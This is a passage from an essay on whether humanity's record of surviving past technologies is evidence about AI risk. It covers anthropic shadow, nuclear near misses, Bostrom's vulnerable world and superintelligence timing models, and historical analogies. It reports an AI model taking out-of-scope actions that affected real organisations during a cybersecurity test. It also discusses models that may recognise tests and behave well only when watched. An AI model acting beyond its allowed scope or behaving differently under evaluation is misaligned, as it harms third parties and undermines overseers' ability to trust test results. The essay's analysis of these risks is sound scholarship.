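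*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) uses made-up numbers to show how the effect is supposed to work. Suppose that in a given period a planet has a 50 per cent chance of an enormous eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 have one, and the inhabitants of 50 survive. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants to study their geology, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high.

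The deadlier a type of event is, the more survivors' records understate how often it happens. If no one could survive an eruption, anyone alive to look back would find none in their past, however common eruptions were. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, therefore argues that nearly four billion years of life on Earth do not by themselves show that planet-destroying events are rare. If that is right, the survival of civilisation so far is no evidence that technology is safe.

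### Thomas's objection

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors will usually have had fewer eruptions than average. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because long survival is much more likely on a planet with few eruptions. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so survivors can estimate the risk in the ordinary way, from the eruptions they find.

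Suppose geologists find one eruption in the past 11 periods. They want to know whether their planet is violent, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, or quiet, with a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds of planet, 10 per cent of eruptions are survivable.

| | Violent planet | Quiet planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
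| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely on the violent planet as on the quiet one. But survival is about 280 times as likely on the quiet planet. Together, these favour the quiet planet by about 72 to 1, the same odds the geologists would have reached if eruptions had never killed anyone.

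Thomas also imagines Jill, who watches the Earth from Mars through all these periods. Her existence does not depend on what happens on Earth, so she would be there to observe any catastrophe, and she can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about its history. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of volcanic risk.

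*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives the first turn should keep the same gun for the second. Someone who plans to do this has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both turns, while someone who plans to switch has about 1 chance in 1,000. The player could never have observed their own death, but they can still infer from surviving that they probably hold the safer gun.

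The argument isn't quite conclusive. Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, which he acknowledges philosophers dispute. The 2022 essay finds that the shadow can return if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. It describes that choice of reference class as arbitrary.

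Selection does matter when someone chooses the cases after the outcome. In another of Thomas's examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found the same thing whatever they ate. If he had chosen ten young people on the same diet and they had all reached 100, it would be good evidence. A historian who studies only the civilisations that lasted has also chosen cases by their outcome.

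Thomas's case is persuasive on the practical question of how dangerous our own situation is. Survival is evidence of safety, and advocates of progress can fairly cite it. But it is no stronger than the evidence from any other run of successes of the same length, and we have only a short run with technologies that could destroy civilisation.

### Castle Bravo

The geologists in the example learn from the eruptions that people survived. For dangerous technologies, the nearest equivalent is a near miss.

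On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two forms of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

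Nuclear scientists had earlier faced a question with far more at stake, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in July 1945, proved them right. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about the atmosphere.

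These were different calculations, so an error in one does not show that the other was unreliable. But Castle Bravo shows that a wrong assumption can put the true answer well outside the range that excellent scientists give. An estimate of a tiny risk should therefore allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose experts put the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but 1 in 1,000 such analyses contains a serious error, and the risk in those cases is really 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

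### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, and missile crews went on alert. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

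In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) credits Petrov with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. He says the same of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. This may overstate Petrov's role, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and ground radar would soon have shown them that no missiles were coming. In 1979 the extra checks worked. A near miss is therefore evidence both that something went wrong and that another safeguard held, and people disagree about how much weight to give each.

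Bostrom cites a 2013 study of near misses that put the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war below 50 per cent. President John F. Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one-in-three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war. Some scholars, however, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low.

The absence of war hardly helps to decide between the two views. Suppose there were ten serious incidents. If each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war was 60 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, it was 95 per cent. Avoiding war was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the more reassuring view. Historians can learn more by finding out what safeguards remained in each incident and how close those safeguards came to failing. Governments kept much of that evidence secret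 for decades, so people at the time often did not know how narrowly they had avoided war.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn no black ball so far, but Bostrom says they have "just been lucky" rather than especially careful.

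The claim that no technology has destroyed civilisation is true only of humanity as a whole. Other people's inventions were black balls for some civilisations. Bostrom mentions the European ships and weapons that devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

His main example of a black ball is imaginary. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is slow, expensive work. Suppose anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have had both the wish and the means. No government could have kept the method secret for long, and nobody in 1930 knew enough physics to rule this out.

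From this he develops the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless certain conditions change. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Three conditions would have to change: states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would accept mass destruction.

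Mass destruction could become too easy, as with the imaginary bomb, but Bostrom describes other routes as well:

- Powerful states could have strong reasons to cause it, for example if whoever struck first in a nuclear war would be safe from retaliation.
- Millions of people could each do a little profitable damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- A technology that everyone reasonably thought safe could have a hidden danger.

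Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The historical record is weak evidence against it, because the hypothesis allows any number of safe inventions before the fatal one. For the same reason, no run of safe inventions could refute it. Drago likewise criticizes Barnett and his co-authors' theory as impossible to refute.

Bostrom argues that full protection would require extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global government. He accepts that this could make totalitarian rule more likely, and since the hypothesis may be false, people could take that risk for nothing. He also suggests more limited steps, such as supervising certain biology laboratories more closely and developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. This assumes that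 people can often tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous, so he adds to his metaphor that the balls have textures that hint at their colour.

### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. No one knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen suspects that people will eventually find one, but admits that this is partly an intuition. In his experience, physicists and chemists tend to share this intuition more than economists do, because they have a stronger sense of how much power is hidden in matter.

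Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry. Leahy predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". His long and sound experience with ordinary explosives gave him no knowledge of nuclear fission.

Nielsen improves on Bostrom's hypothesis by asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, which he thinks changes. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only by spending a large share of the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering is now bringing world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources. If he is right, the older part of the record is the least relevant, since people in 1900 survived partly because no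 one had the means to wipe out humanity.

### Von Neumann's hope

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, John von Neumann (1955), whose computer had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, considered whether humanity would survive its own inventions. The most hopeful answer, he wrote, was that people had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He thought it unreasonable to demand a complete plan in advance, and said that anyone could specify only the qualities people would need, "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

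This is probably the best short statement of the case for optimism, and Thomas's argument supports part of it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, through ice ages, eruptions and plagues, so by the 3/n rule the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is unlikely to exceed 0.0015 per cent.

But the nuclear record is about 2,500 times shorter, so its upper limit is about 2,500 times higher. Von Neumann's own account also makes it doubtful that nuclear weapons are a "similar test". Earlier in the essay, he warned that the world was running out of room to absorb new technology. He feared that even minor advances in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone could devise a defence, and he expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. The world got through those years without a nuclear war, which gives his hope some support, but the ten incidents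 show that this support is weak.

### Richer societies and their defences

A good reply to all these calculations is that they treat the risk as constant. Societies that grow richer and learn more can protect themselves better, as Wildavsky argued. Nielsen gives the example of fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, including on better materials, alarms and building inspections. Matches remained dangerous, but Americans made buildings harder to burn, which a poor society could not have afforded to do on that scale.

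A similar defence might work against engineered germs. Nielsen repeats an observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much per square foot as property in San Francisco. The comparison suggests that a rich country could afford to make the air in its buildings much safer if epidemics became bad enough. Bostrom also accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable defence.

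Defences that keep improving can greatly raise a society's long-run chance of survival. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 300 years is about 5 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every twenty years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 75 per cent. A society in that second position might be right to hurry through the dangerous period, provided hurrying brought better defences sooner without bringing new dangers just as fast.

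Growing wealth does not guarantee that defences will keep up with threats. The two richest military powers built the largest nuclear arsenals. Nielsen points out that discovering a threat can be quick, while defending a whole society against it depends on institutions, which change slowly. He fears that superintelligence would widen the gap by speeding up discovery. Some threats may also have no defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be among them.

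The evidence since the Cold War is mixed. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which has probably reduced one of the largest known risks. Over the same period, the tools for altering germs have become much cheaper and more widely available. No country has yet spent nearly as much on its indoor air as Americans spend on preventing fires.

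## When a past technology is similar enough to AI

The fourth premise of the argument from past progress is that the new technology resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. Vance compares AI to the steam engine, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, and people who fear it often mention the atomic bomb. Each comparison is partly right, but listing more resemblances won't establish whether the premise is true, because any two technologies share many features, most of them irrelevant.

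### What makes an analogy good

In an argument by analogy, two things share some features and one has a further feature, so the arguer concludes that the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785, Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might also have inhabitants.

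We can't judge an argument from a past technology to AI by counting similarities and subtracting differences, because some similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion and others count against it. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have life too. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes give a weaker argument for life on Mars today than for life on Mars back then.

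Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed stricter rules for analogies in 1966. The two things must have observable similarities. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer in the new one. And the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to the familiar one. Physicists once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid. Hesse thought this analogy failed once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, however many other resemblances remained.

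These rules would exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metal. He guessed correctly that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal rods, though he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve.

Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for this. He requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the further feature. This connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical. The new case must also have no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding. Anyone who uses an analogy has to state the connection first, because it determines which differences are critical.

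The encyclopedia also distinguishes between analogies that show only that an idea deserves investigation and those that make the idea probable. Franklin drew the weaker conclusion and ended his list by asking for an experiment. The argument from past progress requires the stronger one, because the fact that AI might turn out like electricity is a reason to study AI but hardly a reason to accept its risks.

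### Johnson's Munich

People in power often skip this kind of checking. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews with senior officials to study the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use historical parallels to work out what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake and what to do about it, as well as to sell policies they have already chosen.

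President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich", as Khong recalls in *Beware of Munich* (2021). Johnson meant the 1938 conference at which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him.

The Korean War also influenced Johnson's advisers, because it suggested that American troops could save a non-communist South. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected in 1964 that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had neither. By Bartha's standard these differences were critical, because they helped explain why the Korean intervention had worked, but the United States still sent troops.

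Khong says that historical analogies generally lead policymakers astray, because they highlight similarities and hide differences. He adds that Munich's appeal rests partly on the claim that Hitler would have backed down if Britain had been firm, which nobody can check. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, which draws on Khong, puts more weight on motive, arguing that people who use historical analogies typically already want a particular answer. Disastrous wars also attract more study than crises that ended well. In 1962 President Kennedy had recently read a history of how Europe blundered into war in 1914, and it seems to have made him more careful over Cuba.

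Comparing AI to a past technology can influence which policies an official favors. An official who thinks of AI as the new steam engine will worry mainly about lost growth and foreign competitors and will be inclined to remove rules, while one who thinks of it as the new atomic bomb will be inclined to add them. Either official may have chosen the policy along with the comparison, before learning much about AI.

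### AI beside medicines, electricity and nuclear technology

The features that matter for this comparison are those that affect how well people can control a technology's harms. Societies learned best from accidents that were visible, quick, limited in scale and reversible, and restrictions worked best where a few people controlled access. The table compares technologies on those features and on whether they can act on their own.

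| | New medicines | Electricity | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Years of trials, then sale | Decades | Decades; nine countries have weapons | New software can reach millions of people in a day |
| Visibility of harm | Good for unusual injuries, poor for common diseases | Good | Good for explosions, poor for low doses of radiation | Good for crashes and obvious errors, poor for hidden faults |
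| Reversibility | Patients can stop, but injuries may last | Users can switch it off | Reactors can close, but a nuclear war is irreversible | Companies can withdraw hosted models but not downloaded ones |
| Control of access | Regulators and doctors | Utilities and building inspectors | Mostly governments | A few companies for the strongest models, nobody for downloaded ones |
| Acts on its own | No | No | No | Increasingly |

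Medicines are a good comparison for a narrow AI system that reads scans or suggests a skin cream, and phased trials suit both. Phased trials suit general systems less well, because they depend on the product working the same way after approval as before it. A pill cannot detect that it is in a trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company's assessment of its own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every phase.

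Electricity is a good comparison for AI's benefits. It enriched societies because nearly every industry found a use for it, and the same is likely to be true of AI. But such wide use also makes the comparison weaker for safety. Electricity became safe partly because a faulty wire burned one building at a time, which gave insurers time to trace the cause. If millions of people use the same AI model, a fault in it can affect all of them at once.

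The clearest difference, in the last row of the table, is that an AI system can take actions people did not intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a British government cybersecurity test, its model Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access, and the usual safeguards were off, so this does not measure how often ordinary use goes wrong. Electricity and medicines have no comparable way of failing, and their history offers little guidance about how to control this kind of failure.

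### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster can compare AI with a set of past cases, called a reference class, rather than with a single technology, and ask how often those cases ended badly. The answer depends on the set. Steam power, electricity, computers and the internet all eventually did far more good than harm. Technologies that let someone kill millions of people have a more worrying record, even though the worst has not happened. Some people instead group superintelligence with intelligent species. The best-known example of such a species is humanity, whose spread wiped out many other large animals.

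AI belongs to several classes, so a sensible forecaster would use more than one. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that AI belongs with electricity, and gives that class a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. She gives the other 10 per cent to a class with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the class she thinks less likely. To lower it to 0.2 per cent, she would have to be 99.5 per cent sure that AI belongs with electricity.

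These numbers are made up, but the effect does not depend on them. Anyone who relies on the good record of general-purpose technologies needs to be nearly certain that it is the right record to use for AI. The calculation can also overstate the risk, since anyone can invent a frightening class of technologies and assign it a probability of a few per cent. A class deserves weight only if its members share a feature that explains why they were dangerous, and if AI has that feature too.

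### The case for AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a careful case for comparing AI with electricity. They distinguish the invention of a method, its development into products, and its spread through the economy. Invention and development can be fast, but spread is slow because organisations have to retrain people, rewrite contracts and rearrange work. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about twenty more years to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit.

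Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in hospitals. They infer that people will have time to find faults, since no sensible organisation would let a system make important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience to prevention, and they oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers.

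The best-known critics wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of them, Scott Alexander, replied that workers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise anything. The critics also think AI will speed up its own development, so very strong systems could arrive while most organisations are still learning to use weak ones.

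The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint article of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the scenario's writers agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that a system with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. On that view, the comparison with electricity may be sound for present AI but offer little evidence about the systems that people fear most.

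### How fast AI has moved

The table uses figures from Todd (2026), who scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time.

| | Forecast | Result |
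|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

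On both tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, so their failure may show how badly a reference class can mislead when a trend has just changed. Todd explains his own errors similarly. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to the old rate. He also underestimated how test scores climb, because a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large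 a step as one from 10 to 20.

These results are less independent than they look, because most of the forecasts would fail together if one underlying trend ran faster than expected. Todd had also argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the results support his view, though he reports that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may have been too high. Even so, the forecasters' errors on capabilities were too large to be explained by a few badly chosen tests.

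Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, however, is about the spread of AI, and the evidence on that is more mixed. Todd reports no large effect on economic output or employment so far, as he and most forecasters had expected. But AI was helping with 5.7 per cent of work tasks about three years after ChatGPT's release, while electric motors took 17 years to reach a similar share of factory power. If the share reaches 12 per cent by the end of 2027, as Todd forecasts, and keeps growing at that rate, it will pass half in about 2031. Growth often slows, and a task done with some help from AI is not equivalent to a machine run entirely on electricity. Still, AI seems to be spreading several times faster than electricity did.

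Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that depend on wide use. A company that develops AI can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

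METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be wrong about the few companies where speed matters most, even if they are right about most of the economy.

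### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Researchers on AI governance have studied the comparison with nuclear technology more closely than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. These works cover the early years of atomic energy, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

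The philosopher Toby Ord draws a warning for AI from the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies learned despite its extraordinary security. He infers that AI developers cannot postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They say that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the weapons.

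Other researchers adapt methods from nuclear arms control. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, and advanced computer chips might play the same role for AI because few companies can make them. The analogy has the kind of connection Bartha asks for, because in both cases governments can count and inspect a scarce physical input. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the chip-intensive training. Controls on chips might therefore slow the creation of dangerous models but do much less to stop their spread.

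The nuclear analogy is weakest for inspection. Many proposals would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material around the world. Critics point out that the agency has trouble enforcing its own rules, that software changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and that private companies lead AI development. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. But the researcher Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

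Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what may fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is true of concepts and proposals, which need only be interesting, but a warning applies to AI only if the cause of the earlier failure is also present today. The Baruch Plan failed because a rival feared permanent inferiority. That fear probably exists today, but showing that it does requires evidence about today's governments.

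Hatz also included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, which helps explain why all of them found some. She notes that many of these scholars acknowledge the limits of a single historical case. Advocates of fast development face the same limits when they rely on the growth that followed the steam engine.

### AI's own short record

The closest comparison for a new AI model is the model before it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims, partly on this basis, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models, given experience with its earlier ones. A misaligned model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Comparing a model with its predecessors is a small version of the argument from past progress, and it avoids many of the differences that weaken comparisons with drugs or dynamos.

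Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

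If earlier AI models caused no catastrophe because they were unable to, people were kept safe by a limitation that developers are working to remove. A model too weak to cause a disaster will not cause one whether its goals are good or bad, so its clean record is no evidence about its goals. Similarly, strict laboratory precautions in the 1970s prevented anyone from learning whether gene-splicing was dangerous. Anthropic's own report lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies with scale as a limitation.

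AI's record is still useful for smaller questions. The British cybersecurity test revealed a type of failure that developers can study and try to fix, and a long series of such tests could show whether fixes last across generations of models. A record of strong models that had the means and opportunity to do serious harm, and did none, would be real evidence of safety. Collecting that record would take time, and METR's estimate suggests that the models are now changing faster.

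Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Rival manufacturers, by contrast, could learn from the findings published after the Comet crashes.

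## Superintelligence compared to risky surgery

Neither AI's short record nor any earlier technology shows how dangerous superintelligence would be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people now alive could gain from building it even if the danger is very high. He compares building it to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient would probably live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years.

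Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that a superintelligence might cure ageing.

This argument, like Bernoulli's case for inoculation, depends on estimates of what people stand to gain and lose. It does not require AI to resemble vaccines or steam engines.

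### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. He assumes that without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate the average life would last about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

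Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is Bernoulli's break-even risk with different numbers. Bostrom's general version is

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. At a constant yearly risk m, a person lives 1/m more years on average, so life without superintelligence is worth q0/m0 and a launch is worth (1 − x)·q1/m1. The formula gives the condition for the second value to exceed the first. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent.

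The threshold depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The acceptable risk also depends on who gets the cure. If one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and the rest still lived 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold for acceptable risk would be about 25 per cent. But 99 people out of a hundred would gain no years, so any added risk of death would bring them no benefit. Bostrom's simple model assumes that a successful launch helps everyone equally.

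### When waiting saves more lives than it costs

The heart patient might also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk of disaster by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate of about 2.5 per cent a year.

Suppose the risk is now 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. After a year's delay, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, but 2.5 per cent of the people who might have benefited have died. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is then 0.975 × 82, or about 80 per cent, so the delay makes almost no difference. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the same delay raises that chance from 50 to nearly 54 per cent and is clearly worthwhile.

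The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

where p0 is the initial risk and r is the rate at which it declines (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Put another way, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If safety never improves, r is zero and this is the 97 per cent threshold again.

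| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, but at different levels of risk. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon done and people launch at a risk of about 1 per cent. If it is very slow, people die during a wait that makes the launch hardly any safer, so the launch goes ahead early with most of the original risk remaining.

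Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is discounting, or giving less weight to years further in the future. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The second is a better quality of life after the launch. The third is diminishing returns, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. D'Alembert made a similar objection to Bernoulli.

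The table adds these one at a time. The thresholds apply if the choice is to launch now or never, and the delays apply to a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing returns | 61% | 8.4 years |

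The 97 per cent figure is the least stable of Bostrom's results. An ordinary discount rate cuts it by more than half but changes the best delay by only a few years.

Discounting makes distant centuries less valuable, which is a reason to wait. But if life after the launch would be far better, a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants that better life to start soon.

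### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes possible, because researchers can then study the system itself. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and then slows as the easier problems run out. The best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

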